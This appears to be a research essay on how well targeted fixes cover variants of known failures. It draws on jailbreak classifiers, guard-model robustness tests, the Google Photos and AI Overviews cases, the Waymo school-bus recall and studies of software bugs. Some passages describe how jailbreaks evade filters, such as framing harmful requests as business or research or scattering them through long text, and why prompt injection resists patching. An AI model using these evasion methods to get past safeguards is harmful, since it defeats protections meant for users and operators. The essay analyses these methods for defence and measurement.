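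This is strong evidence that a filter can cover disguises it was never shown. The result may slightly overstate the filter's coverage, because Sharma and colleagues used their collection of jailbreaks to choose how readily the classifiers should block. The test also used a prepared set of attempts, so no testers adapted their prompts to the new version. As in Peng and colleagues' experiment, coverage improved with more training examples, and adding more kinds of disguise generally helped.

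### Changing what the filter reads

Further testing found two weaknesses in this design. The first classifier missed some harmful requests that were scattered through a longer text. The second classifier received only the answer, and some answers looked harmless without the prompt. More training examples could hardly have solved the second problem, since the missing information was in the prompt.

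In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the prompt and the answer together. This took more computation, so they added a first stage that screens every exchange with little computation and sends only suspicious ones to a slower classifier. In the final system, the first stage is a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers the chatbot already computes. It passes on about 5.5% of traffic, for which the system combines the scores of the probe and the slower classifier. Their mistakes are less correlated than those of two ordinary classifiers, so together they catch more than either does alone.

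To compare the systems, Cunningham and colleagues again paid people to attack them. The researchers counted a jailbreak as high-risk if it got a system to answer more than five of eight test questions with at least half as much detail as an unprotected model gave.

| System | Prompts from testers | High-risk jailbreaks found | Per million prompts | Share of ordinary queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
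| Separate classifiers for prompt and answer | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system, with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The final system refused only 5 in 10,000 ordinary queries, and some of those may really have been harmful. It used about one-fortieth of the computing power of the single classifier that reads both texts.

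One high-risk jailbreak in 198,000 prompts is too few to measure the improvement in coverage precisely. At the first system's rate, that many prompts would have produced about 3.7 such jailbreaks. If each prompt had the same independent chance of success, testers would still find one or none about 12% of the time at that rate. The improvement is plausible, since all three newer systems had lower rates.

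The result also depends on who is searching for jailbreaks. The paid testers found none that made the two-stage system answer all eight questions in detail comparable to an unprotected model. Experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks, but needed considerable effort and automated tools.

### Filters on unfamiliar prompts

A filter can work extremely well against the technique that prompted it. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that a new classifier in Anthropic's Fable 5 model blocks one such jailbreak technique in over 99% of cases. That figure doesn't measure how well the classifier blocks other techniques.

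Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten publicly available filters on 1,300 prompts from public collections, which the filters' developers may have used in training, and 145 new prompts. Many of the new prompts presented a harmful request as ordinary business or research. The filter with the best overall score, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. The smallest drop among the ten filters was 6.5 percentage points.

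Those drops are hard to compare, because 500 of the public prompts were harmless but only 10 of the new ones were. A filter that rarely blocks anything scores much better on the public set because it gets the harmless prompts right, even if it is equally bad at spotting harmful prompts in both sets. The last two columns of the table correct for this with estimates from Young's totals, which assume that each filter got nine of the ten new harmless prompts right.

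| Filter | Accuracy, public prompts | Accuracy, new prompts | Harmful public prompts caught | Harmful new prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 91% | 30% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 85% | 38% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 50% | 47% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 22% | 20% |

LlamaGuard-3-8B caught about a fifth of the harmful prompts in each set, so its apparent 26-point drop on new prompts doesn't mean it got worse at catching them. Qwen3Guard-8B and WildGuard-7B did get much worse on the new prompts.

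Young's new prompts are not near variants of known failures, so the results don't strictly measure coverage. The sample is small, with a margin of error of about 8 points, and Young wrote the prompts expecting such attacks to succeed. Some of the labels are also debatable. One prompt is a question about which security mechanisms protect against social engineering (tricking people into giving up information), which an honest employee might well ask. Young suggests that the filters may have memorised public prompts, but notes that the difference in style could also explain the drop.

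A filter that works well at first can become outdated. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) trained a jailbreak detector on one month of labelled data and tested it over the next nine. Its error rates stayed fairly low but rose over time. The paper attributes the rise to changes in jailbreaks, because as companies train their models to resist the known ones, the ones that still work look different. Regular retraining let the detector adapt, but having people label new prompts every week is expensive, so the paper had the detector update itself. This worked because jailbreaks changed slowly enough for the detector to keep up.

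### Finding failures that nobody reports

Peng and colleagues assume that the operator can recognise a harmful answer after sending it, even if there was no time to check beforehand. This assumption is demanding for jailbreaks, because someone who gets a chatbot to help with a crime is unlikely to report it.

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic looks for such cases. After each answer, the system asks Claude whether the request in the conversation may be harmful and how urgently a person should review it. On Claude Fable 5, this method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%.

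That false-positive rate would be too high for a filter that blocks answers. If 1 in 1,000 conversations were harmful, the method would flag about 780 harmful conversations and nearly 10,000 harmless ones per million. Human reviewers can still work through such a list if they start with the most urgent cases. The 78% figure also depends on the stronger classifier being right, since any misuse that classifier missed is not counted against the method.

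Zhang and colleagues report that since June 2026 the method has uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed, and that the company has also used it to improve its other classifiers.

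## What happened after fixes in deployed products

Companies rarely publish how well a fix worked, so outsiders mostly find out when journalists, regulators or customers run into the same failure again. This has happened with Google's search summaries, Google's photo app and Waymo's driverless taxis. The evidence from these cases is much messier than evidence from a controlled experiment.

### Google's summaries of liver tests

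Google often places an AI Overview, a short summary written by a language model, above its search results. In January 2026, the Guardian reported that some of these summaries gave misleading health information. The Independent's *Google removes multiple AI health summaries ‘as results give misleading information’* reports that the summary for "what is the normal range for liver blood tests" did not account for the patient's age, sex, ethnicity or nationality. Experts warned that seriously ill people might wrongly think their results were normal and miss a follow-up appointment.

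Soon afterwards, Google stopped showing a summary for that question and for "what is the normal range for liver function tests". The Guardian then searched for "lft reference range" and "lft test reference range", where LFT stands for liver function test, and still got summaries for both. A doctor would read all four searches as the same question, but the "lft" versions share very little wording with the other two.

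iAfrica's *Google Pulls Some AI Overviews After Report Flags Misleading Health Information* reports that several hours after the Guardian's article appeared, searches for the "lft" versions no longer returned a summary either. Geo News' *Google scraps AI Overviews for certain medical queries* attributes this check to the technology site TechCrunch. The two original questions still had no summary the following Tuesday, according to Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews as Industry Goes All-In on Healthcare* (2026).

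Google's policy is not to comment on individual removals, but it told the Guardian that it was reviewing the "lft" examples and that it works on broad improvements where summaries miss context. It also said that its clinicians had reviewed the newspaper's examples and found that in many instances the information was not inaccurate. That only partly answers the complaint, because a summary could mislead even if every number in it were accurate. Vanessa Hebditch of the British Liver Trust, a charity, objected that the summaries listed tests in bold without warning that people with serious liver disease can get normal results.

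The "lft" summaries may have disappeared because Google blocked the exact questions in the newspaper, then added the "lft" searches after the Guardian pointed them out. This is one of at least three possible explanations. Such a fix would be an instance rule with an input condition. The later check would then be no evidence of coverage, because the "lft" searches were already known failures by then.

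Google may instead have blocked the whole subject of liver-test ranges, with a change that took some hours to reach all its servers. In that case, the Guardian saw the fix before it had reached every server, and the fix could cover rewordings very well.

The "lft" summaries may also appear and disappear at random. If Google shows a summary for half of all such searches, the chance that both "lft" searches give one in one check and neither does in the next is 1 in 16, or 1 in 4 if the two are so alike that they always get a summary together. Chance is a weaker explanation for the two original questions, which had no summary in either the Guardian's check or Gizmodo's. The search results had also changed in the meantime. When TechCrunch looked, the top result was sometimes the Guardian's article about the removal, which may have affected whether Google produced a summary.

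The Guardian's results best fit a fix that blocked one question at a time, since a fix that detected the subject should also have caught a standard medical abbreviation. But the check used only two rewordings, and a fix that covered half of all rewordings would still miss both a quarter of the time if they were chosen at random. A better test would use searches that no newspaper had printed, such as "is an ALT of 60 too high" (ALT is an enzyme that liver tests measure), and repeat each one many times from different accounts.

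Google did not withhold AI summaries for all health searches, although users would have lost little, because the ordinary results would still have appeared. *Google removes some AI health summaries after wrong advice sparks alarm* (Mathur, 2026) reports that summaries on cancer and mental health remained, and that Google kept them because they linked to well-known and reputable sources. Yet the Guardian had found a summary that told people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat food, the opposite of what doctors often recommend. Hebditch worried that Google could shut off the summary for a single search without dealing with health summaries as a whole. Google still offered to run the search in AI Mode, a separate feature, so a user could have received similar ranges there.

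### The missing gorillas

Google Photos, released in May 2015, uses a neural network to label the people, animals and objects in users' pictures so that users can search for them. That June, Jacky Alciné, a Black software developer, found that the app had labelled photos of him and a Black friend as "gorillas". Google said it was "appalled and genuinely sorry" (PetaPixel, *Google’s Photos App is Still Unable to Find Gorillas*, 2023) and promised a fix.

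The fix banned the label, so the app no longer called anything a gorilla. This prevented the offensive label on every photograph, including those nobody had complained about.

According to an article in the AI Incident Database (2018), a public collection of reports on AI failures, WIRED magazine searched for animals in more than 40,000 images on Google Photos and found that Google had blocked the "gorilla" tag as a workaround. In a 2023 article also held in the database, the New York Times tested 44 images in Google Photos and in similar products from Apple, Amazon and Microsoft, asking whether Google had resolved the issue after eight years of progress in AI. The newspaper found that searching for gorillas in Google Photos still didn't work.

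Forty-four images were enough to test for a ban. If an app finds other animals but returns nothing for a clear picture of a gorilla, a ban is the likely reason. WIRED's much larger collection mostly helps to rule out that the app had overlooked a few difficult pictures.

Because Google's ban hides every gorilla label from users, outsiders can't determine whether the network still confuses Black people with gorillas, no matter how many images they test. Google may have retrained the network so well that it never makes this mistake, or the network may still make it once in every 10,000 portraits. Only Google can find out, by running the network with the ban switched off. The ban also prevents the complaints that would alert outsiders if the problem got worse.

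We can't infer from the ban's length that the confusion persisted, because operators sometimes keep filters out of caution after a model has improved. Google had good reason to do the same, since a single repeat would cause a scandal and few people need to search their phones for photos of gorillas. Suppose one gorilla label in 10,000 was applied to a person and the rest were correct. The ban would then block 9,999 correct labels to prevent one insult, and many companies would accept that.

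Museum of Failure's *Google PHOTOS* adds that Google also blocked "chimpanzee", "monkey" and related tags. The wider ban has more side effects, because users can't find their pictures of other primates by those tags, but it is also more useful. A network that mistakes a person for a gorilla might well rank "chimpanzee" second, so if only "gorilla" were blocked, it would give the person another insulting label.

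Even a longer list contains only the labels that somebody thought of. AlgorithmWatch's *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes* reports later racist outputs from Google's image services. Google replied that it was investigating, and that an accurate model may learn or amplify biases in its training data. These outputs suggest that Google had not found a general fix for this kind of error by then. They don't show that the ban in Google Photos failed, because different services may run different networks.

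It isn't clear whether the ban was still in place in 2025 or 2026. An undated Museum of Failure page says it remained nearly a decade later, but doesn't describe any test.

### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. In autumn 2025, its cars repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped for children and had their red lights flashing and stop signs extended. Texas law requires drivers to stop for such a bus and stay stopped. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator for vehicle safety, opened an investigation on 17 October in response to media reports (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

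Waymo explained the fault to the regulator, NHTSA, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The driving software includes features that stop a car from blocking priority vehicles, such as buses. These features had caused no such trouble until a software release on 20 August changed how the cars predict other road users' intentions. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove the car on to clear the way.

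Waymo's engineers identified this behaviour in October. The company prepared an urgent update outside its normal schedule and installed it on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. On 10 December, it filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the update.

#### Was the fix a rule?

The public record does not show whether Waymo fixed the fault with a rule, a retrained model or both. According to the recall report, the updated software no longer prioritises getting out of the way over staying still for a school bus. Waymo could have achieved that with an override rule that forbids the car to move while the bus's signals are active, a change to how the software scores possible manoeuvres, or a network trained on more examples of school buses. The update also included other improvements around school buses, so even a precise measurement of the results wouldn't isolate the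 effect of one change.

The case is therefore only indirect evidence about override rules. It can show whether a fix that a company had tested and installed on its whole fleet prevented further failures of the same general kind, but not whether a different type of fix would have worked better.

#### The count in Austin

Austin's school district has the most detailed public record, because cameras on its buses film cars that pass illegally. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter from the district's lawyers to Waymo, gives a running total. Later figures come from Campus Safety Magazine's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026) and Education Week (2026). Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reports another pass in March.

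| Date | What had happened by then | Illegal passes known in Austin since the start of the school year |
|---|---|---|
| 18 November 2025 | Waymo had finished the update the day before | 16 |
| 20 November 2025 | The district demanded that Waymo stop driving during school travel hours | 19 |
| 5 December 2025 | Waymo had said it would file a recall | 20 |
| 23 January 2026 | A second federal agency opened an investigation | 23 |
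| 25 March 2026 | Another car passed a bus that was loading children | at least 24 |

Five of the first 19 passes happened after 5 November, when Waymo assured the district in writing that software updates were in place. In one, a student had just crossed in front of the car and was still in the road when it drove past the bus. The district concluded that the updates were "clearly not working as intended". That conclusion was premature, because Waymo didn't finish installing the update until 17 November, and some of the five cars may not have had it yet. The passes in January and March are better evidence, since every affected car had the update by then.

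The rate seems to have fallen. The district's letter gives an average of 1.5 passes a week up to 20 November, and the count rose by four over the next nine weeks. If holidays took up three of those weeks, that is about 0.7 passes per school week, less than half the earlier rate. Chance could produce a drop of that size, but at the old rate, six school weeks would bring four or fewer passes only about 5% of the time.

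The calculation assumes that Waymo's cars met as many school buses as before, an assumption nobody outside the company can check. The district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. A car passed a bus at 7:55 a.m. on 12 January, so Waymo had not withdrawn all its cars during those hours, but it may have sent out fewer.

#### A pass with a different cause

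The US National Transportation Safety Board published preliminary findings on the Waymo car that passed a school bus on 12 January in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car, approaching from the opposite direction, was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistant, a person in Michigan who advises the cars from a distance. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out.

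The recall report describes a fix for cars that move to clear the way. Nothing in that description would help a car whose human adviser has told it that there is no active school bus. For a child getting on the bus, and under Texas law, this is the same failure as in the autumn. The situation was nearly the same, but a different error led to the failure. The November fix could therefore have worked perfectly on the fault that Waymo had diagnosed and still not have prevented this pass.

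Other passes may also have had separate causes. Waymo linked 12 police tickets to the fault it had found, all between 25 September and 14 November. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that schools had recorded more passes, 19 in Austin and six in Atlanta. Part of the difference arises because not every pass leads to a ticket. The first pass that Waymo traced to the fault, on 22 September, did not lead to one, and Waymo learned of it from its own monitoring.

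Human drivers also passed the stopped bus on 12 January. Of the six vehicles that passed it, five were ordinary passenger cars. Waymo's safety board considered how often people pass school buses before it decided on a recall. In a statement to The Robot Report, its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said that Waymo has twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, but that its behaviour around buses should be better. The comparison with human drivers matters for deciding whether the cars should be on the road, but it doesn't measure how many passes the fix prevented.

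#### The regulator's second look

In early 2026, when the NTSB began its investigation, the safety engineer Philip Koopman wrote in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the recall had not fully addressed the issue. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall's remedy was adequate, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles.

"A majority" of the Waymo school bus incidents that NHTSA identified in its earlier investigation happened after 17 November 2025, when the fix was complete, according to the agency's filing, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). The total number of incidents isn't public. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* notes that NHTSA also has to establish what caused the later incidents, so the agency has not yet concluded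 that the fix was inadequate.

The regulator's statement that a majority of the incidents came after the fix shows that the fix was incomplete. It doesn't show how much the fix helped, because the period after it was probably much longer than the period before. Waymo deployed the faulty release widely in mid-September, so its cars ran with the fault for about two months before the update was complete. The later period could cover most of a year. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there were 30 incidents in the two months before and 40 in eight school months after. Then 57% of the incidents came after the fix, although the monthly rate fell from 15 to 5. The statement is consistent with a fix that prevented two-thirds of the passes, as in this example, or with one that prevented none.

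Waymo answered that it had made "significant improvements" around school buses and had received no citations since March 2026. The lack of citations is fairly strong evidence that something improved. At the autumn 2025 rate, Austin alone would have recorded about 30 passes in the roughly 20 weeks of school between the end of March and early November. Some of those would surely have led to tickets, unless the police had stopped issuing them or the cars were keeping away from buses.

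But we don't know that the November update was the cause. Waymo's statement gives no dates for the improvements, and the company may have changed the software again, retrained its remote assistants or altered its routes. Some passes may also have gone unticketed. NHTSA's query was still open on 20 November 2026, when Reuters reported on two further Waymo recalls in The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

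One of those recalls shows how a company can avoid relying on a precise fix. Waymo's cars had sometimes driven into closed freeway lanes, and in an earlier recall over closed construction zones, NHTSA noted that Waymo had restricted freeway driving while it worked on the software. Like the ban on the gorilla label, this kind of restriction works whatever caused the mistake, because a car that never enters a freeway can't drive into a closed lane there. But passengers also lose all ordinary freeway trips. Waymo evidently did not keep all its cars off freeways, because it halted freeway operations nationwide in November 2026, after California had barred its cars from freeways over repeated incidents in construction zones.

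### What incident reports leave out

The cameras on Austin's school buses photograph vehicles that fail to stop. If a Waymo car waits properly, the camera records nothing, so its records can't show whether the old software would also have waited. Public evidence about fixes nearly always has this gap, because people notice the failures that happen after a fix but not the ones it prevented.

To estimate coverage from incidents, we need to know how often the system met the situation. If those situations are otherwise similar before and after the fix, then:

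```
coverage ≈ 1 − (failures after / encounters after) / (failures before / encounters before)
```

Suppose cars passed 20 buses illegally in 2,000 encounters before a fix, and 10 more afterwards. If there were 10,000 encounters after the fix, the failure rate fell from 1% to 0.1%, and coverage was about 90%. If there were only 1,000, the rate stayed at 1% and the fix achieved nothing. A newspaper report of "ten more violations after the fix" would be accurate in both cases.

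The number of failures that people report also depends on how hard they look. The Guardian tried "lft reference range" because it had just written about liver tests, and a school district in a dispute with Waymo has a reason to check its video more carefully. This extra scrutiny would make a fix look worse than it was. Fixes can also look better than they were, because companies tend to act after an unusually bad period, and a more normal one often follows regardless. That matters less for Waymo, which traced the rise in passes to a particular software release.

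These cases are a biased sample. If Google had blocked all the rewordings of the liver question at once, news outlets would have had no remaining ones to report. Companies presumably fix many failures that never reach a newspaper, and some of those fixes must work well. We therefore can't estimate how often fixes fall short in general from the number of well-known ones that did.

Reported incidents are more useful for disproving the claim that a fix covers every case than for measuring how many cases it covers. A single summary for "lft reference range" shows that Google's fix did not then cover every way of asking the question. No number of months without a reported failure could prove that the fix was complete, because perhaps nobody asked, or nobody complained.

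The operator of a rule layer can measure its effects much better than outsiders can. The network still produces its original output before a rule replaces it, so the operator can save both outputs each time the rule fires and have people check a sample. They would see which failures the rule prevented and which correct outputs it spoiled. Google could have done this for every photograph that its network would have labeled "gorilla". To find the failures the rule missed, people would also need to check inputs on which it did not fire.

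## What engineers report, and how often fixes fail in ordinary software

Companies seldom publish measurements of their rule layers, but researchers have asked engineers how they write and maintain the rules. For *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022), Shankar, Garcia and colleagues interviewed 18 engineers who keep models running in products. The engineers quoted earlier on the Egyptian president's name and the invented opening hours were among them. The researchers wrote up the same interviews again in 2024, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence.

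### Who writes the rules, and why

The 18 engineers worked at companies of all sizes, in fields such as self-driving cars, banking, advertising and cybersecurity. Shankar and colleagues found them through personal contacts and open calls on Twitter and in professional chat groups, so they are not a random sample. The researchers recruited them in 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT came out, so the interviews provide little evidence about rules around today's chatbots.

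Eight of the engineers said dealing with a bug in a running model usually took a long time, so they looked for quicker ways to restore performance. According to Shankar and Garcia, this mostly meant adding rules and filters. Some teams also switched to an older or simpler model until they had repaired the current one, or ran a separate model for each customer so that one failure wouldn't affect every customer.

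Only a few of the engineers described particular rules. One worked on a cybersecurity model that looks for unusual events, and used rules based on knowledge of the field to decide which events to show. Another described a system that allocates resources among customers. At the start of the Covid pandemic, fixed rules reserved some of those resources for hospitals. These rules set a priority that the company didn't want to leave to the model, so they were not really a fix for a bad output.

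The chatbot team found many of its filters by watching the product. It released the model to a very small share of customers, then slowly to more. When a suggested reply looked odd, a colleague would ask the engineers whether to write a rule against it. Such a rule starts from a single known failure, so its author has to generalise, as this team did with its filter for times of day.

The interviews don't show how often such rules work, because Shankar and colleagues recorded what engineers do but did not test the rules. The engineers may not know either. One who worked in finance said that feedback on the model's predictions comes at least two weeks late and sometimes doesn't come at all.

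Ten of the 18 engineers add failures from real use to the data on which they test new models, and they could test rules on the same data. Some companies also run a new model in "shadow mode", where it makes predictions on live inputs but users don't see them. An engineer could run a new rule the same way and check the outputs it would have changed before it affects anyone.

### How rules age

A hand-written condition can become outdated when the data changes. One engineer who worked with text had to keep updating the code that prepares it for the model, because the most common words changed. Another had sorted numbers into fixed ranges, which became useless as the data shifted. Neither case involved an override rule, but a rule triggered by a list of words or a numerical limit can go out of date for the same reason.

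Five engineers said that staff turnover also made hand-written data checks hard to sustain, because a newcomer may not understand why a predecessor chose a certain limit. Another described parts of a system that nobody touched because they were already in use and their main developer had left the company. Rules accumulate under these conditions, which helps explain why the engineer mentioned earlier considered it too risky to remove old filters.

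A manager at a self-driving car company described the opposite approach of replacing many small components with fewer, larger neural networks. The manager thinks this eliminates whole classes of bugs caused by dependencies between components. The approach also leaves engineers fewer places to insert a rule.

*It Comes in Notebooks* (2026) draws on more recent interviews with 13 practitioners in Europe, held between December 2024 and March 2025. It covers how engineers turn a prototype into a product, so it is a less direct source on fixes for failures found after release.

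### Corrections on top of corrections

In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015) drew on their experience at Google to warn about "correction cascades". A team has a model for one problem and needs to solve a slightly different one. The quick solution is to train a second model that makes small corrections to the first model's output. The second model depends on the first, so it is harder to predict what an improvement to the first will do. If the team adds more corrections, it can reach a point where making any one part more accurate makes the whole system worse.

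*Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) also shows that improving one model can make the overall system worse. Both papers are about trained models, but a hand-written rule can cause the same problem. Suppose an image classifier often labels squirrels "sea lion", and its operator adds a rule that changes "sea lion" to "squirrel" in photographs taken far from the coast. In one month, the rule corrects the labels of 45 squirrels and spoils those of 5 sea lions in inland zoos. The operator then retrains the network, which now labels all but 2 of those squirrels correctly without the rule. The unchanged rule now corrects only 2 labels and still spoils 5, so it does more harm than good.

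Sculley and colleagues recommend teaching the original model to tell the cases apart, or accepting the extra work of a separate model. They also advise teams to review old experimental code branches regularly and remove those they no longer need. They cite the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because of obsolete experimental code. Old rules can therefore be risky to leave in place as well as to remove.

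### "You can't patch a brain"

Some security writers go further and claim that nobody can reliably patch a neural network the way programmers patch ordinary code. Their main example is prompt injection, in which a language model wrongly treats text from a user or a document as an instruction and can then do something its operator never intended.

Schulhoff writes in *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit* that "you can patch a bug, but you can't patch a brain." He says that after patching a bug in ordinary code, you can be 99.99% sure that you have fixed it, and after patching an AI model, 99.99% sure that you haven't. He gives no data for this number, so it is only an illustration. Schulhoff ran a large prompt-injection competition and sells courses on AI security, so he has both relevant experience and a commercial interest. His example is a prompt-injection flaw that someone reported in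 Comet, Perplexity's AI web browser. Perplexity said it had patched the flaw, but the flaw was still there, and a second patch didn't remove it either.

Schneier and Raghavan (2026) write in *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* that companies can block particular prompt injection techniques once someone has discovered them, but cannot block prompt injection in general with today's language models. In their view, nobody knows whether a model that receives trusted commands and untrusted text through the same channel can be made immune.

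Willison (2022), in *You can’t solve AI security problems with more AI*, objects to using one AI model to filter the inputs or outputs of another, because nobody can be sure that the filter catches everything. He argues that a filter that works 99% of the time is no good against attackers, because they will look for the remaining 1%. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, an attacker who made 500 attempts would have more than a 99% chance of succeeding at least once. Such a filter might also block legitimate requests, such as asking a translation program to translate an article about prompt injection.

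The argument is much weaker for failures that nobody is trying to cause, because ordinary users don't search for gaps in a fix. Willison himself accepts that 95% may be enough for some applications. Even against jailbreaks, the best filters in the experiments described earlier stopped most altered prompts, so a patch with gaps can still prevent a large share of failures.

"You can't patch a brain" is a claim about the network, whereas a rule layer is ordinary code. DeepRM's rule blocks every attempt to start a nonexistent job, but it doesn't make the network any more reliable.

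### Bad fixes in ordinary software

Schulhoff's other claim, that a patched bug in ordinary code is almost certainly fixed, is easier to test because many software projects keep public records of their bugs. In *Has the Bug Really Been Fixed?*, Gu, Barr and colleagues (2010) studied three such projects: Ant, a tool for building programs; AspectJ, an extension of the Java programming language; and Rhino, which runs JavaScript programs.

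Gu and colleagues call a fix bad if it misses some of the inputs that trigger the bug, or if it breaks something else. Their two measures, "coverage" and "disruption", correspond closely to coverage and side effects as defined here. One bug in Rhino, a missing feature for handling calls to methods that don't exist, led to both kinds of bad fix. The programmer's first fix left out one type of call, and the programmer admitted in a code comment to having "no idea" what to do about it. The second fix handled every type but broke other behaviour. The third worked, and the whole process took three months.

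To estimate how common this is, Gu and colleagues looked at reopened bugs, meaning bugs marked as fixed that later needed more work. They read the comments to find out whether a bad fix was the reason. The last column of the table combines their figures.

| Project | Bugs on record | Reopened | Reopened because of a bad fix | Bad fixes as a share of all bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,200 | 377 | 66% | 4.8% |
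| AspectJ | 2,162 | 86 | 73% | 2.9% |
| Rhino | 847 | 38 | 80% | 3.6% |

Across all Apache foundation projects, including Ant, Gu and colleagues counted 1,977 bad fixes and 830 duplicate reports of them, together 9% of all recorded bugs. Without the duplicates, the share is 6.3%. These rates combine fixes that missed some inputs with fixes that broke something else, so the share that missed some inputs must be lower. But Gu and colleagues note that their method misses any bad fix that didn't lead to a reopened bug. Either way, the rates are far above the 0.01% that Schulhoff's figure would imply.

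Programmers often make the same mistake as the writer of a narrow rule. According to Gu and colleagues, they usually test a fix by rerunning the program on the input that failed, and move on if it works. Kim, Sinha and colleagues also note in *Automated Bug Neighborhood Analysis for Identifying Incomplete Bug Fixes* (2010) that a fix may leave a related form of the same bug in place.

With ordinary code, however, a tool can search for the cases a fix missed. Gu and colleagues built one that starts from the sequence of steps the program took on the failing input, then examines similar sequences to look for an input that still triggers the bug. In another part of Rhino, the same error could occur at six places in the code, and the programmer had fixed two. The tool found the other four in two rounds. It detected all six bad fixes the researchers tried it on, although they first had to simplify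 the code by hand.

### Variants of earlier security flaws

Security flaws are a harder test of fixes, because attackers search for whatever a patch has missed. Project Zero, a security research team at Google, tracks zero-days, which are flaws that attackers exploit before a patch is available. In *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020*, Stone (2021) reported that a quarter of the year's detected zero-days were closely related to publicly known flaws. WeLiveSecurity (2021) gives the count as 6 of 24, and quotes Stone as saying that some attackers had to change only a line or two of code to get a working attack again. One Internet Explorer flaw was a variant of three earlier flaws that attackers had already exploited.

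Stone (2022) found a higher share in the first half of 2022, and Google's *The ups and downs of 0-days* (2023) covers the full year.

| Period | Zero-days detected | Variants of earlier flaws | Share | What counted as an earlier flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 24 | 6 | 25% | publicly disclosed |
| 1 January to 15 June 2022 | 18 | at least 9 | at least 50% | patched |
| All of 2022 | 41 | 17 | 41% | reported |

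The definitions differ, so the table doesn't establish a trend. The period to June 2022 most closely matches the question of whether a patch stops near variants, because all of those earlier flaws had been patched. Stone judged that more thorough patching and testing could have prevented at least half of that period's zero-days. *A review of zero-day in-the-wild exploits in 2023* (Stone and Sadowski, 2024) counts 97 zero-days that year, but the total doesn't show how many were variants.

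### What these rates count

The 41% figure is the share of variants among flaws that attackers exploited and somebody detected, not the share of patches that fail. If software companies had patched 2,000 flaws and attackers had found a way around 17 of the patches, the failure rate would be under 1%. Attackers also have good reason to look near a patched flaw, because the patch shows them where the weakness was.

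Gu and colleagues report bad fixes as a share of all recorded bugs, probably including many that nobody fixed. If so, the share of fixes that were bad is higher than their rates. Their definition is also very strict. A fix that handles 999 of 1,000 triggering inputs still counts as bad, and so would even the best of the jailbreak filters.

These figures cannot be compared with the coverage of a rule layer to determine whether ordinary fixes work better. They do show that incomplete fixes are common in ordinary software, so a rule around a neural network can miss nearly identical failures for reasons unrelated to the network.

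### Removing a whole class of bugs

Ordinary code has an advantage when programmers can find the cause of a bug and remove it everywhere. The standard example is SQL injection. Many programs query databases with commands written in a language called SQL. If a program builds a command by pasting in whatever a user typed, the database may run part of that text as a command.

A database query can go wrong even without an attacker. SQL uses apostrophes to mark where text begins and ends, so a search for the surname O'Brien can fail if the database takes the apostrophe as the end of the name. A programmer could add a special case for O'Brien, but the search would still fail for D'Souza. A parameterised query solves the problem for all names. The program sends the command with a placeholder and sends the user's text separately, so the database never reads the text as part of the command.

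Willison (2025) says that parameterised queries protect his systems completely against SQL injection. Programmers can forget to use them, but once someone reports the mistake, they know how to correct it and restore complete protection. A missed variant therefore means that someone didn't apply a known solution somewhere in the code. When a filter on a language model misses a variant, its developers can add that variant to their examples, but they still don't know what else the filter misses.

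In 2022, Willison wanted AI companies to offer a similar way to separate an operator's instructions from other people's text. Most now provide a "system prompt" for instructions, but he wrote in a 2024 update that it doesn't protect reliably. A database uses fixed code to keep commands and text apart, while a language model has to learn the difference from examples and can get it wrong.

Operators can still remove some classes of failure with code outside the model. Schulhoff recommends ordinary security measures such as restricting which data a system can reach. If a chatbot has no access to customer records, no prompt can make it reveal them, even one nobody anticipated. But it also can't answer customers' legitimate questions about their own records.
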